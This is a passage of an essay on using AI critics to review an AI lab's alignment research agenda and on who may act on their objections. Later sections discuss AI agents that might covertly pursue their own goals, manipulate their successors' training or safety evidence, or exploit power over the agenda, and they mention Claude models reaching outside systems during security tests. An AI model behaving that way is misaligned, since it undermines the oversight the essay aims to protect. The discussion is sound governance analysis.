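The lab can run the critic twice, first without showing it earlier critiques or the lab's answers to them. If the critic rediscovers a known problem, as GiveWell's models did 11 times, the lab learns something about how good the critic is. This run should also leave out the lab's justifications for its choices, because models can adopt the reasoning given for a plan as evidence that the plan is sound. In the second run, the critic sees the list of earlier critiques and looks for what is missing, which should reduce repetition. No study appears to have compared these arrangements, so this recommendation is based on argument.

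In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best of eleven systems caught 71, and all eleven together caught 93. Running the same model three times did not uncover more errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

Finding those extra errors takes much more reading. The best system made 512 comments and the eleven together made 3,641, so the 22 extra errors came with 3,129 extra comments, or about 142 for each error. At GiveWell's pace of 15 critiques an hour, reading the extra comments would take more than 200 hours. Many would repeat each other, and some would identify real faults in the original papers. Coverage rose quickly with the first few systems and then levelled off, so two or three models from different developers are probably enough for most reviews.

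At least one person reading the critiques should know the sub-problem well, because critics often misunderstand the work. GiveWell found that AI did not help filter the critiques it had generated. But the person who knows a sub-problem best is often the one who proposed it, and so has a motive to dismiss objections as confused. A second reader from another team can guard against this.

Readers should also be able to see the critic's intermediate output, because correct objections can be lost when findings are merged into a final review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviewed 22,977 papers for AAAI-26, a large AI conference. The system worked in stages, each checking for one kind of weakness, and then merged the findings into a single review. In a test with planted errors, the stage that checked significance caught 53% of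 the errors in its area, but the finished review mentioned only 45%.

### How accurate AI critics are

OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, is an early example of a model trained as a critic. People inserted bugs into code and wrote critiques of them, and OpenAI used these to train a version of GPT-4 to critique code. Evaluators preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases where the code contained naturally occurring mistakes. It also reported bugs that didn't exist, though less often when a person worked alongside it.

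Later tests moved from code to whole papers. *FLAWS* (2025) used 713 pairs, each made up of a paper and a planted error that undermined one of the paper's main claims. GPT-5, the best model tested, located 39.1% of the errors when it could name ten suspect passages. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, detailed instructions raised GPT-5.5's detection rate to 81% on machine learning papers. According to Litvak, the best setup in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found 71.6% of errors across eight subject areas. A good critic in 2026 can therefore find most planted errors that a reader can confirm by looking at the paper, though these figures do not measure progress cleanly because the errors differ from test to test.

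The results are worse for questions closer to those an agenda raises. In the test by Biswas and colleagues, the finished reviews caught 76% of planted errors in correctness and 45% of those about significance. Among 320 written comments from authors and reviewers at the conference, the most common complaint about the AI reviews was that they judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Zubeldia and colleagues left such judgements out of their test because these generally have no clear right answer.

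The test most relevant to alignment is in *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026). The researchers undertook it because automating alignment research requires models that can find flaws in research proposals. They reconstructed experiment plans from published machine learning papers and made a near-identical copy of each plan with one methodological flaw. For instance, the altered plan might change a second factor along with the one under study, so the result could not show which factor was responsible. The typical edit changed 2% of the text.

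Claude Opus 5 identified the sounder plan in both orders of presentation for 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, where guessing would give 25%. When it scored plans one at a time, it gave the sounder plan the higher score 68.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Scoring plans one at a time is closer to reviewing an agenda, since a lab has no copy of its agenda with the flaw removed to compare against.

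These numbers have errors in both directions. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a group of models found easy, and they estimate that 14% of the remaining pairs were not clearly valid, which would lower the scores. But each altered plan had only one planted flaw, and real plans can have several that interact. Ebadian and colleagues consider their figures optimistic estimates of how well models would do in real oversight.

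When the models erred, they often named the planted flaw but dismissed it as standard practice, or preferred the flawed plan because it was more specific. They did much better when told that one of the two plans contained a flaw. A lab should therefore ask its critic for particular faults rather than an overall verdict. But every pair in this test contained a flaw, so the test cannot show how many faults a model would invent if told to look for one in a sound plan.

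An objection to an agenda's priorities is often a prediction that another line of research would go better. The evidence on how well AI models make such predictions is mixed. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gave models two research ideas and asked which would score higher on a set of benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than guessing, while a system built for the task chose correctly 63.6% of the time. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models beat chance at such choices, and tests five newer models on the harder task of predicting the scores of 288 ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains small models to predict which of two ideas will do better.

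In all these studies, a benchmark shows which idea was better, usually soon after someone tries it. There is no such test for an agenda's priorities, so a critic's success at finding errors in papers is weak evidence of how far to trust its judgement of those priorities.

### Planting flaws to measure a critic

Published scores will not tell a lab how well its own critic does on its own plans, since the prompt, the model and the subject all make a large difference. The lab can measure this directly:

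1. Collect completed projects, or parts of them, that it has good reason to think were sound when planned.
2. Make a copy of each plan and alter one claim or step so that the copy is flawed.
3. Run the critic on every version in a separate session, with its usual prompt and no hint about which versions are flawed.
4. Show a reader the claim in question and the critic's output, and ask whether the critic objected to that claim. The reader should not know whether it was the altered version.

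The detection rate is the share of flawed versions in which the critic objected to the altered claim. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound versions in which it objected to the unaltered claim. Suppose a lab tests the critic on both versions of 40 plans, and it objects to 28 of the flawed claims and 8 of the sound ones. Its detection rate is 70% and its false-alarm rate is 20%. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 3.5, which the lab will need when it sets its evidence thresholds.

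The estimate is rough because there are so few plans. If the two groups are treated as independent samples, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 6.7. The lab should also keep separate figures for different kinds of objection. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, a panel judged 67% of the mathematical objections to machine learning papers false, compared with 3% of general objections across both fields.

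A published "false-positive rate" may not be the rate the lab needs. Zubeldia and colleagues report rates below 10% for most systems, but they mean the share of a system's objections that were clearly false. If a critic raises 100 objections and 9 are false, its rate by this definition is 9%. If each of those 9 concerns a different sound claim, the critic objected to 30% of the sound claims in a set of papers containing 30 of them, but to 1% in a set containing 900. The likelihood ratio depends on the share of sound claims the critic objects to, which can't be calculated from the published rate alone. Litvak did not measure false objections.

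Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. An edit can clash with the rest of a document, whereas people who hold a mistaken belief tend to write a plan that is consistent with it. Whoever plants a flaw must also have thought of it, so the test cannot include the kind of mistake that nobody at the lab has imagined. If an AI model plants the flaws, similar models may find them easy to recognise. The models found nearly every error in Litvak's first set, so he had to make the errors subtler.

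He did this partly by deleting information, and all seven errors that no system caught were deletions. From one paper he removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system asked about it. This is a serious weakness for an alignment lab, because the most important fault in a decomposition may be a missing sub-problem. The lab should test the critic by deleting a sub-problem that the lab knows it needs, along with every reference to it, and checking whether the critic notices.

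A lab can also test the critic on real flaws. It can give the critic old plans that failed for reasons the lab now understands, provided the model's training data does not include the outcome. It can also withhold a list of known problems, as GiveWell did by accident, and count how many the critic finds.

A lab cannot measure how often its critic objects to sound decompositions of the alignment problem, because nobody has a decomposition that is known to be sound. It can test the critic on experiments and individual claims and then extrapolate to decompositions. Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues about how far to trust such extrapolation, and no planted-flaw test has settled the disagreement.

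### How much criticism people can take in

An accurate critic can still produce more criticism than its readers can use. The largest randomised study of how people respond to AI criticism took place at ICLR 2025, another AI conference. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of giving reviewers AI feedback on about 19,000 of their reviews. Most of the feedback asked reviewers to make vague comments more specific. The AI commented only on the reviews and did not look for errors in the papers.

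Reviews were revised by 26.6% of the reviewers who received feedback, against 9.4% of the control group. The reviewers who received feedback took up 17.7% of the AI's suggestions. The acceptance rate for papers did not change significantly. The trial shows that optional AI criticism can lead people to revise their work, but it did not test whether the criticism was right. Thakkar and colleagues also found that reviewers who had fewer suggestions took up a larger share of them, perhaps because short lists are easier to act on. However, the number of suggestions depended on the review and was not assigned at random.

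An AI system reviewed papers for AAAI-26. Survey respondents rated its reviews above human ones for finding technical errors, but complained that they raised trivial points and were too long. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and senior committee members who answered said that an AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper. The survey was voluntary, so the respondents may not be typical.

The curl project shows how much time reviewers can lose when nobody limits the number of reports. Curl is a free program for transferring data, and a small team of volunteers and maintainers checks reports of security flaws in it. The project used to pay for genuine reports, and people began submitting plausible AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. In July 2025 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, estimated that about a fifth of that year's reports were worthless AI output and that only about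 5% of all reports described genuine vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours. Even at the low end, that is 30 person-hours of work for each genuine flaw.

Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. But AI had also helped the project a great deal. In autumn 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to search the code and sent the team a long list of possible faults, which led to roughly 50 fixes. He understood the tools and sent the results in good faith, while many of the people who sent earlier reports had apparently not checked them at all.

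Unlike curl, an alignment lab controls the critic, so it can decide in advance how many hours its staff will spend reading and limit the number of objections to fit. At 15 objections an hour, a reader with four hours can take about 60. The lab should also ask the critic to rank its objections by how much of the agenda would have to change if they were right, because a limited list could still be full of trivial points.

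### Sorting the objections

The readers do not have to decide whether each objection is correct. They have to decide which ones deserve someone's time, and five questions are enough for this:

1. **Did the critic understand the plan?** If it attacked something the lab does not do, the reader corrects the mistake and asks once whether any objection remains.
2. **Is the objection new?** If not, the reader attaches it to the existing entry and notes any new argument or evidence.
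3. **Is it material?** It is material if accepting it would change an experiment, a priority, the decomposition or the goal.
4. **Which assumption does it touch?** The reader names an entry in the record or adds one that was missing.
5. **What is the cheapest test?** This is the least work that could change the lab's opinion of the objection.

The table applies these questions to five invented objections to the agenda described earlier, which combined human judges, a probe of the model's internal activity and a monitor of its written reasoning.

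| Objection | Understood? | New? | Material? | Assumption | Cheapest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges will rush because the lab pays them per answer | No, it pays by the hour | – | – | – | Tell the critic and ask again |
| The probe may not work on the next model | Yes | No | Yes | Internal patterns carry over between models | Run the old probe on an early version of the next model |
| The monitor has the same blind spots as the model it watches | Yes | Yes | Yes | The monitor's errors are independent of the model's | Compare it with another developer's model on planted harmful plans |
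| The agenda should cite more work on interpretability | Yes | Yes | No | – | None needed |
| Nothing covers several copies of the model working together | Yes | Yes | Yes | Missing from the record | Check whether the monitor reads messages between copies |

The last objection would be easy to lose because it has no existing entry to attach to, and it may be the most important of the five. A reader who finds no matching assumption should therefore look harder at the record.

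A reader should not discard an objection just because it is familiar. GiveWell's staff already knew about most of the critiques they found useful, and they had not yet addressed some of those problems. If several critics raise the same unanswered objection without having seen each other's work, that is some evidence for it, though weaker than it seems if the critics are models trained on similar data.

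The quickest way to test an objection can be to ask a colleague, for example whether the monitor reads certain messages. Other objections need an experiment, such as a comparison of two monitors. GiveWell's researchers asked the model for sources only after a critique seemed credible, because asking for heavy citation at the start had made the critiques worse. A lab can likewise save the slower checks for objections that pass the first three questions.

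The first reader will sometimes set aside objections that deserve investigation. A lab can estimate how many by having a second person reread a random sample of the objections set aside. Suppose the first reader sets aside 51 of a critic's 60 objections. If the second reader checks 20 of those 51 and finds two that deserve investigation, then about five of the 51 probably do.

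## Decide in advance who may act on an objection

Suppose a lab's readers have kept nine of a critic's 60 objections, and one of them is that human oversight, the probe and the monitor all depend on the model's written reasoning. The lead of the monitoring work thinks this is wrong, a researcher on another team thinks it is serious, and the head of research is busy with a release. Unless the lab has already settled who decides, the answer will probably come from whoever is most senior or most stubborn. If the lab chooses the judge after reading the objection, it can pick someone who will give the answer it wants.

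### Six separate powers

"Authority" over research sounds like one thing, but acting on an objection involves at least six powers:

1. to raise the objection, so that it enters the record
2. to require an answer from the people whose work it concerns
3. to order a test
4. to stop a line of work, for a time or for good
5. to change the priorities, the decomposition or the goal
6. to accept the risk of leaving the objection open

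People often use the sixth power, accepting a risk, without noticing. If the monitoring lead never replies to an objection, the lead has in effect accepted the risk for everyone who will rely on the monitor.

Mistakes with these powers vary greatly in how much harm they do. An unnecessary test may waste an afternoon, but an unnecessary change to the decomposition may waste months. Wrongly accepting a risk may have no visible effect until a misaligned model is in use. A lab should therefore let many people order tests, but require agreement before anyone changes the decomposition or accepts a risk.

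To illustrate the trade-off, suppose three people judge each objection independently, and each backs a sound objection 60% of the time and an unsound one 20% of the time.

| Rule | Sound objections that go forward | Unsound objections that go forward |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three may act | 94% | 49% |
| Two must agree | 65% | 10% |
| All three must agree | 22% | 1% |

The first rule suits a test that needs few resources, because it misses few sound objections. Requiring unanimity guards against needless changes to the agenda but would block almost four-fifths of the sound ones. A lab can combine the two rules by letting any one person order a test, then showing the result to everyone who must agree on a change. The percentages are invented, and real colleagues do not judge independently. If they share a bias, adding more of them helps less than the table suggests.

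### Who could hold the powers

Whoever may act on an objection needs to understand the work, have little stake in the answer, act in time, and be required to explain the decision afterwards to someone who can challenge it. No candidate does well on all four. The ratings below are based on argument, because nobody appears to have compared how these candidates handle objections to a research agenda.

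| Holder | Knowledge | Independence | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of the criticised work | Highest | Lowest | Hours | To the head of research |
| Board or trust | Low | High if its members have no financial stake | Weeks or months | To the company's mission, and for a board also to shareholders |
| Executives | Second-hand | Low where money is at stake | Days | To the board |
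| Internal review team | High | Moderate | Days or weeks | To executives |
| Outside evaluator | Depends on access | High if the lab is not its main customer | Weeks | To the public, if it may publish |
| AI critic | High on documents, low on unwritten reasons | Uncertain | Minutes | None |

The lead of a sub-problem should be free to change its experiments, since they will have to work with the results. But leads have a motive to dismiss objections to their own sub-problems, so they should not be able to close those objections.

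Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is at the other extreme. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust has five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and public policy, and the company has tried to insulate them from any financial interest in it. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, from Anthropic's stock market filing, that the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board's directors but cannot dismiss the chief executive. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reports that a spokesperson said in 2023 that the trust could not dismiss any other employee either.

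The trust's board majority may also be less secure than it sounds. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three of the seven directors outright. It only nominates the seventh, who needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control.

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must brief the trust regularly and get its approval for the choice of outside reviewers. The trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing its risks with those its competitors already impose, both the board and the trust must approve the report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a newsletter commentary on the August 2026 report, Mowshowitz noted that the trust had not asked for an outside review and thought it should next time.

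A body like this could sensibly decide whether to change an agenda's goal or accept a very large risk, but it is too far from the work to judge a probe's training labels. The board's own safety and risk committee has a similar limitation. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the committee's current members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

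Executives have the advantage of being able to move staff and money between teams quickly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a series of changes the company made to its alignment and security work within about a month, after Claude models had reached outside systems during security tests in 2026. The changes were prompted by an incident rather than a critic's objection, but they show how fast a lab can revise its work when its leaders want to.

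Their weakness is that they have a commercial interest in the answer. In a public reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reprinted, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued that the company has far more influence on safety if it stays at the frontier. He also listed decisions that had cost it money, including holding back its most capable models from general release between February and June 2026. An executive who makes such sacrifices may still struggle to accept an objection if acting on it would take the company off the frontier, because the strategy depends on staying there.

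The labs' published policies nevertheless leave most final decisions to executives. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who implements the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about a model's development or deployment. They must then share the decision and the internal feedback with the board and the trust. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior safety staff recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk, though the board may reverse the decision. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, approve responses to dangerous capabilities.

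An internal review team, such as Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, can know nearly as much as the lead without having to defend the lead's work. For its pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the company's work, Anthropic (2025) asked for reviews from this team and from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern, and it said it chose to publish promptly instead of waiting for everyone to agree. The team's role was therefore advisory. No decision about a model depended on the pilot report, so the case does not show what would happen if the team objected just before a release.

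The team did have another way to be heard. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of the team's review, which *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025) lists among its evidence. Anthropic shared the team's draft again for the report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). For a later report, on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic let the team read the passages it withheld from the public. Managers will find it harder to suppress an internal objection once an outsider has seen it. But the team's members still work for the people whose decisions they examine, and these reviews were about whether a model was safe enough, which is a narrower question than whether the lab is doing the right research.

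### What embedded evaluators may do

In September 2026 Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The first evaluators started work within weeks. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees, so that outsiders would understand its systems almost as well as it does.

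According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions about risks or the company's practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest of three tiers, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

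OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

The case for embedding evaluators is stronger for a research agenda than for a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version cannot catch problems from early in development, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is working to become an embedded evaluator. Still, someone who sees only the finished model is unlikely to learn that three teams rely on the same assumption.

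The main argument against relying on these evaluators is that the labs choose them and set the terms. Anthropic will pay Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter reported in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the labs they assess.

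Anthropic has described METR's powers as investigating and publishing. These can have real effects. For example, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of one risk report along lines that METR's updated review had anticipated. But the powers do not include ordering an experiment or moving a researcher. This limit is probably right for outsiders, who would otherwise end up reviewing an agenda they had helped to write.

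### A release and an agenda are different decisions

Most of the powers described so far concern one model at one time, whereas a research agenda covers what people will study over the next year, often for the sake of models that do not yet exist. Someone who decides on a release can demand more evidence and so influence research indirectly. In the running example, though, that person might see three reassuring results, from the judges, the probe and the monitor, and have no reason to ask whether one mistake could explain all three.

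Anthropic's policy, the most detailed of the three, does not name anyone who can change the alignment agenda. Anthropic promises to send its Frontier Safety Roadmap to all full-time employees, the board and the trust. It says that the Roadmap may change, but not who must approve a change. The rules for changing the policy itself are much stricter. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose the change, and the board must approve it after consulting the trust.

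The closest thing to a power over the agenda is the Responsible Scaling Officer's duty to oversee how the policy is carried out, including whether the work has enough resources. The officer could use this duty to keep an alignment goal staffed, but it is less clear that they could use it to replace the goal with a better one.

Staff who object to the agenda have little formal help either. Anthropic lets employees report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, promises to investigate promptly, and gives the board quarterly updates on the reports. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, a board member must be among those who can receive it. These are good protections, but they don't cover research on the wrong problem, because that is not a breach of the policy. The yearly outside review also checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the results were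 good. Anthropic may have internal rules for handling objections to the agenda.

The OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks also cover model capabilities and safeguards, and neither appears to give anyone power over alignment research priorities. A lab has to look outside AI for a division of powers that an organisation has used for years.

### NASA's technical authority and formal dissent

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. Insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organisation had contributed to the accident as much as the foam had. The managers responsible for the schedule and budget also controlled exceptions to the technical requirements.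 The Board recommended that an independent technical authority, funded from outside the shuttle programme, be responsible for those requirements.

NASA now has two lines of authority. Programme managers are responsible for cost, schedule and completing the mission. Technical authorities for engineering, safety and health are responsible for the standards, and their funding does not depend on the programme they judge. When a safety risk remains, the technical authority must agree that it is acceptable and the programme manager must formally accept it. Any people put at risk, or their representatives, must also consent. NASA divides the sixth power among people with different interests, whereas most labs give it to an executive.

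Anyone who disagrees with a decision can be persuaded, disagree but support the decision, or file a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendation. The case then goes to the next level of management and can go as far as the head of the agency. The dissenter can take the decision away from the manager who first made it, but does not gain the power to decide.

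In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching *Discovery* until engineers had redesigned part of the foam on its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, who led the agency, overruled them. He reasoned that NASA might lose the shuttle to loose foam but not the crew, who could shelter at the space station. The two officials recorded their disagreement but did not try to block the launch, and the flight was safe. Unlike in 2003, the objection and the reasons for it reached the head of the agency before he made the decision.

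NASA delayed the other launch because of engineers' doubts. During a shuttle flight in November 2008, a fragment broke off a valve in the fuel system. NASA had planned the next launch for 12 February 2009, but engineers were not satisfied that a second broken valve would be harmless. After several more reviews, the shuttle flew on 15 March.

These cases show that the channels could carry an objection upwards and could delay a launch. They don't show that the system prevented an accident. The shuttle flew 22 more missions after *Columbia* without losing a crew, having lost two in its first 113 flights. If the risk had stayed at 2 in 113, the probability of 22 safe flights would have been

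(1 − 2/113)²² ≈ 0.68.

The safe record is therefore weak evidence, because it was the more likely outcome even if nothing had improved. Formal channels also do not guarantee good judgement. In February 2026, more than twenty years after the accident, NASA published an investigation of the crewed test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, and the agency's head said the most troubling failure was poor decision-making and leadership.

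An alignment lab would also lack some of what makes the design work. NASA's technical authorities can point to a written requirement and ask why a programme wants an exception. A research agenda has few such requirements, although a record of its assumptions, each with the finding that would make the lab drop it, could partly serve the same purpose. A small lab may also be unable to spare its best researchers for a separate line of authority. A misaligned model also puts the public at risk, and the public cannot sign a consent form. The lab's nearest substitute for that consent is a board or trust with a duty to the public.

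### Whether an AI critic should have more than a voice

Anthropic has already given an AI critic formal standing. Mowshowitz writes that its August 2026 Risk Report includes an official review by Claude. One of Claude's concerns was close to his own, that a lab which knows how it will measure alignment is likely to manage its models to suit the measure. Anthropic published the criticism in the report, where any reader could take it up. Mowshowitz doesn't suggest that Claude could do more than raise the objection.

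Josh Clymer argued for eventually going much further in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025). He thinks safety researchers should aim to replace themselves with AI agents, and that they could do so before working out how to align a far more powerful system, because the agents would take over that job. Roughly, he sets two conditions for the handover. The agents must be at least as capable at the research as the human experts they replace, and developers must have good reason to trust them to do the work as intended. That includes ruling out that the agents behave well only when they suspect they are being tested.

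Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan, inspired partly by Clymer's, in which people hand over the main responsibility for research once agents outperform them at every relevant alignment task. They doubt that anyone could establish that agents had met this condition, because one of the tasks is steering a body of research, and people are bad at judging how well that is done. Each generation of agents would also help to show that the next one is safe. If the first assessment is wrong and that agent is covertly pursuing its own goals, it can undermine the later assessments. Even well-meaning agents may eventually propose solutions whose arguments no human can follow.

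A defender of Clymer could fairly reply that heads of research have never passed such a test either, and labs let them steer anyway. If the AI only has to steer better than the person now in charge, the standard may be easier to meet than it sounds. But human leaders differ, so a second one can often see what the first missed, while a thousand copies of a model may all have the same blind spot. A lab can also question a head of research about a bad decision years later, and dismiss them if their answers are poor. The lab can stop using a model, but that doesn't give the model a comparable reason to be careful.

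An AI critic may also have a conflict of interest. In its policy, Anthropic warns that AI systems in wide use inside AI companies may have opportunities to manipulate their successors' training and the evidence about their safety. Giving a critic power over the agenda would create such an opportunity. For example, the lab could respond to the objection about written reasoning by moving staff away from monitoring that reasoning. This could be an excellent idea, but it would also help a critic that had something to hide. The lab can check the argument without knowing the critic's motive, but it should not let the critic carry out the change.

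For now, then, the critic should have no power to stop work, change the agenda or accept a risk. Purely advisory status has a cost too, because busy people can ignore advice. Between the two, a lab can let the critic trigger a test but not a change. No lab appears to have published a trial of this, so the details here are a proposal:

1. The lab draws up a list of tests that the critic may request, each of which adds scrutiny. The critic may request a second check on a monitor, but not that anyone turn the monitor off.
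2. The critic states in advance which result would support its objection and which would count against it.
3. Researchers run the test unless someone gives a written reason for refusing, which the review team then reads.
4. The result goes to the lead and the review team, and the critic's power ends there.

The critic also needs a budget. Chen and colleagues paid roughly $4 an hour to run a research agent. At that rate, four 48-hour tests a month would cost about $770, plus staff time and any large training runs. A fixed number of tests gives the critic a reason to choose carefully, and limits the harm if the critic wastes them on trivial questions or tries to keep researchers busy.

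If most of the critic's tests turn out to be worth running, the lab can add more tests to the list. This record would not justify letting the critic redesign the decomposition, because a model that picks informative experiments may still be unable to tell whether a set of sub-problems is complete.

### The powers in the running example

Under the proposed division of authority, the critic may follow up its objection about written reasoning by triggering the test already in the record. This test counts how often the reasoning mentions a hint. The lead of the monitoring work can improve the test but must give a reason to refuse it. If the reasoning seldom mentions the hint, the review team can pause new monitoring research for two weeks while the executives consider a fourth sub-problem. Monitors already in use should keep running during the pause, because switching them off would remove a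 safeguard.

The last row of the table follows NASA's principle that the person responsible for the work should not be the only one to accept its risk. At the first three levels, if a change is not made, someone senior to the person who could have made it must accept the risk. Nobody inside the company is senior to the board, so at the level of the goal the trust must agree and an outside evaluator must publish an opinion. If the review team and the executives disagree, they write a joint statement of the facts and their reasons, and the board decides.

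| Power | Experiment: relabel the probe's examples | Priority: move staff from monitoring to auditing | Decomposition: add work on making written reasoning accurate | Goal: limit the harm a dishonest model could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an objection | Anyone, including the AI critic | Anyone, including the AI critic | Anyone, including the AI critic | Anyone, including the AI critic |
| Require an answer | Anyone who sorts the objections | Review team | Review team | Review team or board |
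| Order a test | AI critic within its budget, lead or review team | AI critic within its budget, head of research or review team | AI critic within its budget, executives or review team | Board or trust, by commissioning an outside review |
| Stop work | Lead | Head of research, or review team for two weeks | Executives, or review team for two weeks | Executives |
| Make the change | Lead | Head of research | Executives, after a written opinion from the review team | Executives, with the board's approval |
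| Accept the risk of leaving the objection open | Head of research | Executives, if the review team agrees | Board, after a written opinion from the review team | Board and trust, after an outside evaluator publishes an opinion |

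## Set the evidence threshold for each kind of change

Once a lab has decided who may change each part of its agenda, those people need to know how sure they must be that an objection is right before they act on it. Weather forecasters, doctors and statisticians have long made the same kind of decision, and a lab can borrow their methods, though the case for doing so rests on argument.

### The basic rule

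Suppose that changing course costs C whether or not the flaw is real, that continuing on a real flaw costs L, and that the change would remove the whole of that loss. If p is the probability that the flaw is real, the lab can expect to lose C by changing and pL by continuing. Changing is the better choice when pL > C, which means when

p > C/L.

The evidence threshold is the ratio C/L, the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. Forecasters call this the cost-loss model, and *Predictability and economic value* traces it to Ångström in 1922. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, apply it to a governor who must decide whether to evacuate a city before a possible hurricane. If evacuating costs a tenth of what the storm would destroy, the governor should order it whenever the probability of a hurricane is above 10%, even though many evacuations will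 prove unnecessary.

In the running example, the lab has read its protocols and confirmed that human oversight, the probe and the monitor all depend on the model's written reasoning. The critic now also objects that this reasoning does not reflect what the model computes. Adding a fourth sub-problem, to make written reasoning accurate, would take the alignment team 4 months. If the objection is right and the lab keeps its current agenda, the team will waste 10 months on research that it has to redo. The threshold is therefore 4/10, or 40%.

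Other changes have other thresholds. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Change | Claim that would justify it | C | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment: relabel the probe's examples | Some of the labels are wrong | 0.1 | 2 | 5% |
| Priority: move staff from monitoring to auditing | Auditing would catch more than monitoring | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| Decomposition: add work on accurate written reasoning | Written reasoning does not reflect what the model computes | 4 | 10 | 40% |
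| Goal: limit the harm a dishonest model could do | Nobody can show that the model is honest | 15 | 20 | 75% |

The thresholds rise with depth in this example because the time lost to making a change grows faster than the time wasted by wrongly not making it. Relabelling takes a few days, whereas a new decomposition interrupts half-finished work. A deep change can still have a low threshold if enough time is at stake. If pursuing the wrong goal would waste 300 months instead of 20, the threshold for changing the goal would also be 5%.

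A small change can also raise the threshold for a larger one. If relabelling would save 2 of the 10 months at stake, the fourth sub-problem could save only the remaining 8, and its threshold would rise to 4/8, or 50%. The threshold also rises if the fourth sub-problem is only a partial remedy.

Doctors use very different thresholds for different treatments. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which can kill quickly, so a doctor may treat it even when it is not very probable. Before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung, a doctor will want to be almost certain it is cancer.

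The threshold can vary as much within one disease. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews a study in which doctors read invented cases of possible tuberculosis in patients with HIV and chose whether to treat, test or do neither. Judging by their answers, they would treat an unstable hospital patient at a 3.4% probability of tuberculosis, but a stable one only at about 80%. A lab could similarly ask its managers how they would respond to invented objections, each with a stated probability of being correct. If the head of research would not relabel the examples even at 50%, then either the calculated threshold of 5% leaves out a real drawback of relabelling or the head of research is too reluctant to change.

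When the threshold is low, most alarms will be false, and people may stop responding to them. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith treat the fable as a cost-loss problem. Running up the hill costs six villagers an hour's work, together worth $60, and a wolf would take $600 worth of sheep, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10% likely. But the villagers stop coming after a few false alarms. In Roulston and Smith's simple model, where people respond to more of the warnings when the threshold for warning is higher, the best threshold for a very cheap precaution rises from nearly zero to about 58%.

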